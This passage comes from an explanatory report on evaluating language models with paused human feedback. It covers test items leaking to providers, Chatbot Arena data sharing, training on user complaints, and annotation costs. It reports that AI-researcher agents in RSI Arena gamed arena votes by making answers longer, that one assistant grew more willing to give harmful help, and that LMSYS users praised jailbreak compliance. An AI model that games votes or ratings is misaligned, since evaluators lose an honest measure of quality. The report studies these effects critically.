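| A model running on the tester's own machines | Before step 1 | Nobody passing on the transcripts |
| Zero retention, where the provider agrees to keep no log | Step 1 | The provider deleting the text |
| API terms that exclude training | Step 2 | The provider keeping to the terms, and the customer not having agreed to an exception |
| An opt-out from training | Step 2 | The opt-out covering every account used in the test |

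OpenAI's terms for its API, the service that programs use to reach its models, belong in the third row, but terms can change. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues report in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) that before March 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed it to use API data to improve its models. They advise researchers to read the latest data policy before testing a commercial model.

### Test items sent through ChatGPT

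Balloccu and colleagues estimated how much test material researchers had given OpenAI during ChatGPT's first year. They found 255 papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023, of which 212 evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of those, or 42%, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website instead of the API. OpenAI said in its policy for the website that "we may use your content to train our models". Users could opt out, but there was no evidence that any of these researchers had.

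The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For 142 of these datasets, the researchers sent more than 95% of the whole set or of the part they were using. These counts are partly guesswork, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it mentioned a sample. They also couldn't count unpublished experiments.

Most of the 90 papers appeared before OpenAI opened its ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, but some researchers were still using the ChatGPT website that September. Many small studies used the website because it was free.

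A provider would have trouble removing benchmark items from its logs, because researchers add instructions to them and sometimes change the wording, so the items no longer match the published test. The instructions also make the logs more useful for training, even without the right answers.

Several of the papers included the answers, which Balloccu and colleagues consider the worst kind of leak. A paused evaluation on a chat website would routinely produce logs that include the answers.

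The study measured what OpenAI could have trained on but did not establish what it used. Balloccu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, after updates, ChatGPT did better on benchmarks it had already been exposed to. This is consistent with a leak, but general improvements to the model could have had the same effect.

### Votes in a public arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects human responses on a much larger scale. A visitor to the site writes a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

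P( i beats j ) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The vote comes too late to improve either answer, but it may help later models, because providers can get the data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, in a version from about mid-2025, offered providers "who wish to improve their models" early access to data from the conversations in which their own model had answered. Arena tells its users that it may share their conversations with providers and release them in public datasets.

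Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used records of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models to examine how evenly this data was divided among providers. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received a combined 29.7%. Providers that hosted their own models for the site could log every question sent to them, while those that relied on another company for hosting could often request only 20% of the data involving their models.

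Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that its experience there prompted the study.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed several findings. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% when models with public weights are included.

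Access to last month's questions is useful because questions recur. Cohere received nearly 200,000 single-question conversations from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December questions came up again word for word in January.

To measure what a provider could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer beat one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

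| Share of training data from the arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena replied that the result isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena, because the test used a fixed set of questions and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on similar questions, so the gain with real visitors could be smaller.

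The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the votes. The copies learned from samples of arena conversations, so they may have benefited mainly from seeing what visitors ask.

### Choosing a version by its votes

Votes can influence which version of a model is released, even if nobody trains on them. A provider can enter several unreleased versions under anonymous names and release the one that people like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

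According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site gathers at least 1,000 votes on an unreleased model, unless the provider withdraws it, and then privately sends the provider the results. If the provider releases the model, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

The new votes matter because the highest of many scores is partly luck. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points when there are 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as votes accumulate. On the site's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, complained that LMArena's first replies had avoided the separate problem that providers could submit dozens of versions and keep the other scores secret.

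New votes correct the published score, but the provider has already used earlier votes to choose what to release. LMArena considers this a benefit because it believes a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. For a tester, this means a model's weights can depend on people's responses even when the provider can truthfully say it didn't train on them.

### Are ordinary users' replies worth training on?

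Most people who tell a chatbot "that's wrong" or ask it for a missing detail want a better answer and are not testing it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such replies in two public collections of real conversations. LMSYS came from the Chatbot Arena site, and WildChat from people who shared their logs in return for free use of GPT models.

The researchers labelled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A provider that selected conversations this way would miss most of the feedback and add a lot of noise.

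In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and the user was encouraging it for complying. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reinforce some of this rule-breaking.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini answer the original requests again, once without seeing the complaint and once after reading it. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to the 80 fairly short questions in MT-Bench and to 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

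| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints increased three of the four scores on MT-Bench but lowered all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already explicit about what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such clear instructions less closely.

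They also tried a method that uses only whether the user praised or criticised an answer, which is close to training on verdicts. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral started much lower and improved in most cases, though far less than it did by imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers.

### When the judge misses the repair

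*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, from September 2026, attributes such results to the way researchers score the answers. Its experiment with planted faults, described earlier, found that feedback helped models repair them. The paper's team also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The rate for the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 26% to 53%.

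A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the problem. The researchers then asked it simply which of the two revisions was better. When only the revision informed by the complaint had worked, the judge should always have preferred it, but did so in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. With planted faults, the rates were 55% and 81%.

The judge appears to favour changes in style over repairs to the content. It also did worse on problems it couldn't fix without help, since a model that can't find a fault will have trouble recognising that someone has removed it. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions to answers with planted faults. It picked the repaired answer 88% of the time when it could fix the fault itself, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback to do so.

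This might explain why Liu and colleagues saw losses on WildBench but not on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4 judged both. WildBench is harder, so GPT-4 may have missed more of the improvements there. But the 2026 experiments involved no training, and a reply that helps fix one answer won't necessarily make a good training example.

The percentages from real conversations are also weaker evidence than they appear. People who checked whether revisions had resolved the problem agreed closely with the judge on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on real complaints (0.24). The judge also read the complaint before deciding whether a revision had resolved it, which favours the revision written with access to the complaint.

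Even a valid complaint may not apply to anyone else. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. A model used to sort the real feedback classified only 48% of it as relevant to everyone asking the same question, and the researchers left out the rest. People in a paused evaluation can avoid some of this waste by keeping their feedback to the item's stated requirements.

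More detailed feedback helped more, as in the theory and the retry experiments. In tests with planted faults, telling Gemini 3 Flash only that something was wrong raised its success rate by about 3 points. Saying what was wrong raised it by 6, and saying how to fix it raised it by 9. For Qwen, the gains were about 10, 17 and 32 points.

### Votes that did go into training

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it unusually easy to see how votes feed into training. Ten AI models acted as researchers, each training its own copy of the same NVIDIA base model. In the first stage, they had six days and no human feedback. Visitors at a conference and online then compared the ten resulting assistants in a blind arena.

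In the second stage, each AI researcher received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own assistant, including the questions, both answers and the votes, and had three more days to continue training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, trained its final assistant directly on this feedback.

After a second round of voting, Huang and colleagues compared each assistant's rating in both rounds with that of NVIDIA's own finished assistant, which hadn't changed. They adjusted the ratings for answer length and formatting. Eight of the ten assistants rose relative to NVIDIA's, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected share of the votes against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 54%.

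Some of the AI researchers had learned what wins votes. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and one AI researcher concluded that length was "the only lever". The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Length doesn't explain all the gains, since another assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

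The assistants became more popular but not much more capable. On 12 benchmarks, the median change closed only 2% of the original gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. The assistants that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on the benchmarks. One assistant gained 68 points with voters while its score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of three more days of work and computing time. They could have given some of the AI researchers the same time and budget without the votes, or with votes shuffled between comparisons. All ten gains also depend on the rating of the same NVIDIA assistant. If voters in the second round happened to underrate it, all ten would seem to have improved.

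### Why outsiders can rarely trace a reply

RSI Arena's researchers could look at the training records. Outsiders have neither the logs nor the training data for most commercial models, so they have to look for signs in the models' answers.

One way to check for a leak is to ask the model to reproduce or complete benchmark items. Balloccu and colleagues point out that this can miss a leak because some commercial models have filters that stop them from repeating their training text, and because training on an item can improve a model's answers without making it memorise the wording. A reply like the one about the parking charge is even harder to find if the provider kept only the corrected answer.

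A tester could look for an effect on scores instead. Suppose they write 1,000 new items, split them at random, and enter half into a chat service with the right answers. When the provider releases its next model, the tester runs it on both halves through an API whose terms prohibit training on inputs. If the model scores 60% on the unsent half, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 3 points. The tester could detect a gain of 6 points or more, but would probably miss one of 2 points.

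A clear difference would be good evidence that the new model was trained on the conversations, although it couldn't show which reply caused the difference. If there were no difference, the provider might have left the conversations out of training, or trained on them with too little effect to measure.

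## What pausing costs

In a paused evaluation, the tester has to replace used-up items, because testing for leaks requires new ones. The tester also has to pay for someone to give feedback and for the extra text the model reads, give up most parallel running, and repeat the run for each comparison. The feedback may vary from person to person and get worse as people tire.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 items, the model takes 30 seconds to answer each item and a person takes 2 minutes to give feedback on each answer. Without pauses, the tester can run 50 items at a time and finish in ten rounds, or 5 minutes. If the run pauses at every item, it takes 500 × 2.5 minutes, or about 20.8 hours. At $40 an hour, the person's time costs about $833, including $167 for waiting for the model.

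Testing three kinds of feedback in three item orders takes nine runs, or 187.5 hours of a person's time and $7,500. If the items have answer keys, a program can supply the verdicts and right answers, so only the three runs with critiques need a person. That reduces the total to 62.5 hours and $2,500.

Using the same person for every run would distort the comparison, because by the second run they would know the items and might write better critiques. But new people need training. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) lists $6,528 for 163 hours of main annotation, or about $40 an hour. Calibration by experts and training for reviewers cost another $4,000, or 38% of the total spent on human evaluation.

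Keeping earlier items in the context also makes the run more expensive. If each of 500 items adds 500 tokens and nothing is removed, the model processes 500 tokens for the first item, 250,000 for the last, and about 63 million over the whole run, compared with 250,000 if nothing carries over. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that is $125 instead of 50 cents. Retrieving 16 earlier cases per item, as StreamBench did for diagnosis, would keep the total to about 4 million tokens.

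### How long a response takes

The time per response depends heavily on the task. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made a total of 10,800 judgements of models' answers in about six hours each, or roughly 6 seconds per judgement. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people reviewed stories paired with feedback and added short comments, taking a median of 82.3 seconds per example. Grading a student's research proposal against a long list of criteria takes one to two hours, according to *Exposía* (2026).

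An older study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023), falls between these extremes. Workers took about 6 minutes to mark the irrelevant, false and missing information in a long answer, and about as long to compare four answers to the same question. The paper also cites the makers of the original dataset, who reported that writing each answer took about 15 minutes.

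The next table applies these times to 500 items at $40 an hour, leaving out time spent waiting for the model.

| Response | Time each | Time for 500 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 6 seconds | 50 minutes | $33 |
| Short comment | 82 seconds | 11.4 hours | $457 |
| Errors marked in a long answer | 6 minutes | 50 hours | $2,000 |
| Long answer written from scratch | 15 minutes | 125 hours | $5,000 |
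| Proposal graded against many criteria | 1–2 hours | 500–1,000 hours | $20,000–40,000 |

Correct answers take a long time to write, but they can be reused for every run and every model, whereas a critique applies only to one attempt. Over three runs, marking errors would take 150 hours, compared with 125 hours for writing all the answers once.

The tester can no longer reuse the answers if a provider may have trained on them. Writing 500 new ones would cost another $5,000, six times as much as the 20.8-hour run in the example, and the tester would also need new questions.

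### Four forms of feedback on the same task

Those times come from different tasks, so they don't show what a tester would save by asking for simpler feedback on the same items. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, tested this at the University of Florida with 149 people. Each person had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips, each with a one-sentence description. Half the descriptions were correct. Each person used one form of feedback throughout:

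- answering yes or no to whether the description was accurate
- selecting the wrong words
- replacing the wrong words
- writing freely

The researchers kept the results of the 136 people whose responses reached a minimum quality score. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing freely took the longest, with no significant difference between the two. People sped up during the session, especially after the first 25 clips.

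The quality score was the share of a description's parts, such as the person, the action and the object, that someone handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, partly because accurate added details earned extra credit. Over the last 25 clips, its score dropped sharply and fell below those for selecting and replacing words. By then, people were writing free text faster than others were replacing words, so they may have been putting in less effort.

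Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description matched its clip. The table shows their accuracy.

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Shahriari and colleagues conclude that free text is worth its extra cost when accuracy matters most, and that yes-or-no answers may be better value on a large scale. The evidence for this is thin, because they used only ten test clips and included the person's feedback in the prompt. In the yes-or-no condition, the prompt stated whether the person had judged the description accurate, then asked the model the same question. The scores therefore measure how well the models used feedback in their context, not whether they could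 check a new clip without help.

The team also tried a less demanding substitute for free text, using the language model Llama 3 to rewrite simpler feedback as full sentences. Rewriting word replacements this way raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but rewriting yes-or-no answers lowered it from 65% to 26% because Llama often invented the missing details.

### Tired and inconsistent people

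In Florida, quality dropped within half an hour, and the 20.8-hour run would need more than 40 sessions of that length. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) cites earlier research in which annotators also did worse with longer sessions and more repetition. In a paused run, the model would get its worst feedback near the end, when its memory should be helping most. The tester might then mistake the effects of the person's fatigue for a sign that the model had stopped learning.

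One person's judgments can be inconsistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label text from research papers and repeated 80 items without telling them. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of those items, and the other did so for 67. One annotator also labelled 5.6% of the items from recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day.

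Different people may also give very different amounts of help. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), three people assessed graduate students' writing and left comments in 24%, 90% and 100% of cases. The assessor who commented in 24% of cases identified an average of 3.8 problems per comment, while the other two each averaged 1.3. If each assessor had given feedback to a different model, the models' scores would partly have reflected these differences between assessors.

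People don't always disagree this much. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave ratings with an average correlation of 0.967. A tester can check a person's consistency by showing them some earlier answers again. In the worked example, 25 repeats would add 50 minutes and about $33.

### Choosing which items get a person

The tester can also ask for human feedback on only some of the items. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, studied an early version of this problem, in which people compare answers from two models and a tie reveals little about which is better. They prioritized the prompts where the two models' output probabilities differed most. For two sizes of the Flan-T5 model, this reduced ties among the top 20% of prompts by up to 54% compared with a random order. When they compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, a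 model from another family, the better of their two measures reduced ties by only about 10%. They warn that the method can over-represent some kinds of prompts, and recommend it for deciding what to annotate first, not what to leave out.

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, included the cost of each item in the choice:

maximise Σ zₓ × Utility(x), subject to Σ zₓ × Cost(x) ≤ B

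Here zₓ is 1 if a person evaluates item x and 0 if not, and B is the budget. An item's utility can be, for example, how much an automatic metric's scores for it differ between models. In translation and summarisation, the best methods needed about 70% as many human-evaluated items as random selection to rank models equally well. In translation, the hardest items for models also tended to take people longer, so choosing them can raise the cost.

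A later method decides during the run, which is closer to a paused evaluation. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, compare several models' answers to each item and decide whether to pay for the right one. Their program treats each model's answer in turn as if it were right and calculates how much the models' scores would vary. It then requests the right answer with probability

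q = max( V × H, η )

V is the largest of these variances, H is the remaining uncertainty about which model is best, scaled from 0 to 1, and η is a minimum that shrinks over time. If all the answers are identical, q is 0. To correct for the uneven selection, the program divides each model's loss by q, so an item it had a 10% chance of choosing counts ten times.

The method needed up to 71.67% fewer right answers than the strongest alternative to identify the best model. When it only had to find a model within 2.5% of the best score, it needed 20% more right answers than the strongest alternative on one of the ten datasets and 28% more on another. The right answers came from the datasets, not from people. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) reports savings across 23 datasets, but it also assumes that the source of answers is reliable, and a tired annotator may not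 be.

These methods choose items that help rank models, and those may be the wrong ones for teaching a model. If every model gives the same wrong parking charge, £15.83, the item is useless for ranking, and the program from Turrin and colleagues would never request the answer. Yet correcting that mistake could help with every later item about part-hours. Yen and colleagues found that testers who only want to pick a model can do so from a short run with feedback, using about as much compute as fresh attempts, or less.

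### Responding only to failures

Suppose the model in the worked example gets 60% of the items right and a program checks its answers. The person then responds only to the 200 wrong answers instead of all 500, which cuts the run to 10.8 hours and the cost to $433. Without an answer key, the person has to check every answer before deciding whether to comment. At the students' pace of 6 seconds per judgement, this would add 50 minutes, but checking an essay takes much longer.

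The person would also miss answers that were right for the wrong reason, such as a parking charge that is correct only because two mistakes cancel. The program should still save the right answers, because those were the most useful entries in StreamBench's memory.

### Using a simulated user

A simulated user costs far less. The budget in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* includes $500 for about 46,755 calls to commercial models, or roughly 1 cent each. At that price, 500 simulated replies would cost about $5, although replies that depend on a long conversation would cost more. The items would still have to run one after another, so if each reply took 5 seconds, the run would last 4.9 hours.

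The tester saves the money but gets a score that may not hold with real people. A tester can also combine the two. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues for dividing a budget between expensive, strong raters and cheap, weak ones. This can work for grading, because the tester can use the strong ratings to estimate the average error in the weak ones and correct the final score. With feedback, the correction comes too late, because the model may already have used a bad comment on later items.

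### Running items in groups

The tester can still run some items in parallel by letting the model answer several before the person responds to any of them, but the model then answers each item in the group without feedback on the others. With 64 candidate rules, the halving algorithm from the theory section makes at most six mistakes with feedback after every item. When feedback comes after each group instead, a group that contains a mistake still eliminates at least half the remaining rules, so at most six groups can contain one, but the algorithm may get every item in those groups wrong.

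| How the 500 items run | Time with one person | Most mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20.8 hours | 6 |
| Model answers the next item while the person responds | 16.7 hours | 12 |
| Groups of 10 | 17.1 hours | 60 |
| Groups of 50 | 16.8 hours | 300 |

These are worst cases, and a language model might lose much less on an ordinary benchmark. Even so, a tester with only one person giving feedback has little reason to use groups. Having the model work one item ahead removes nearly all the waiting, and each answer misses only the feedback on the item just before it.

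Grouping items becomes worthwhile when several people share the work. With five people, groups of 50 items would take 3.4 hours instead of 16.8. The wage bill would hardly change, at about $683, but the model would learn from five people who may disagree.
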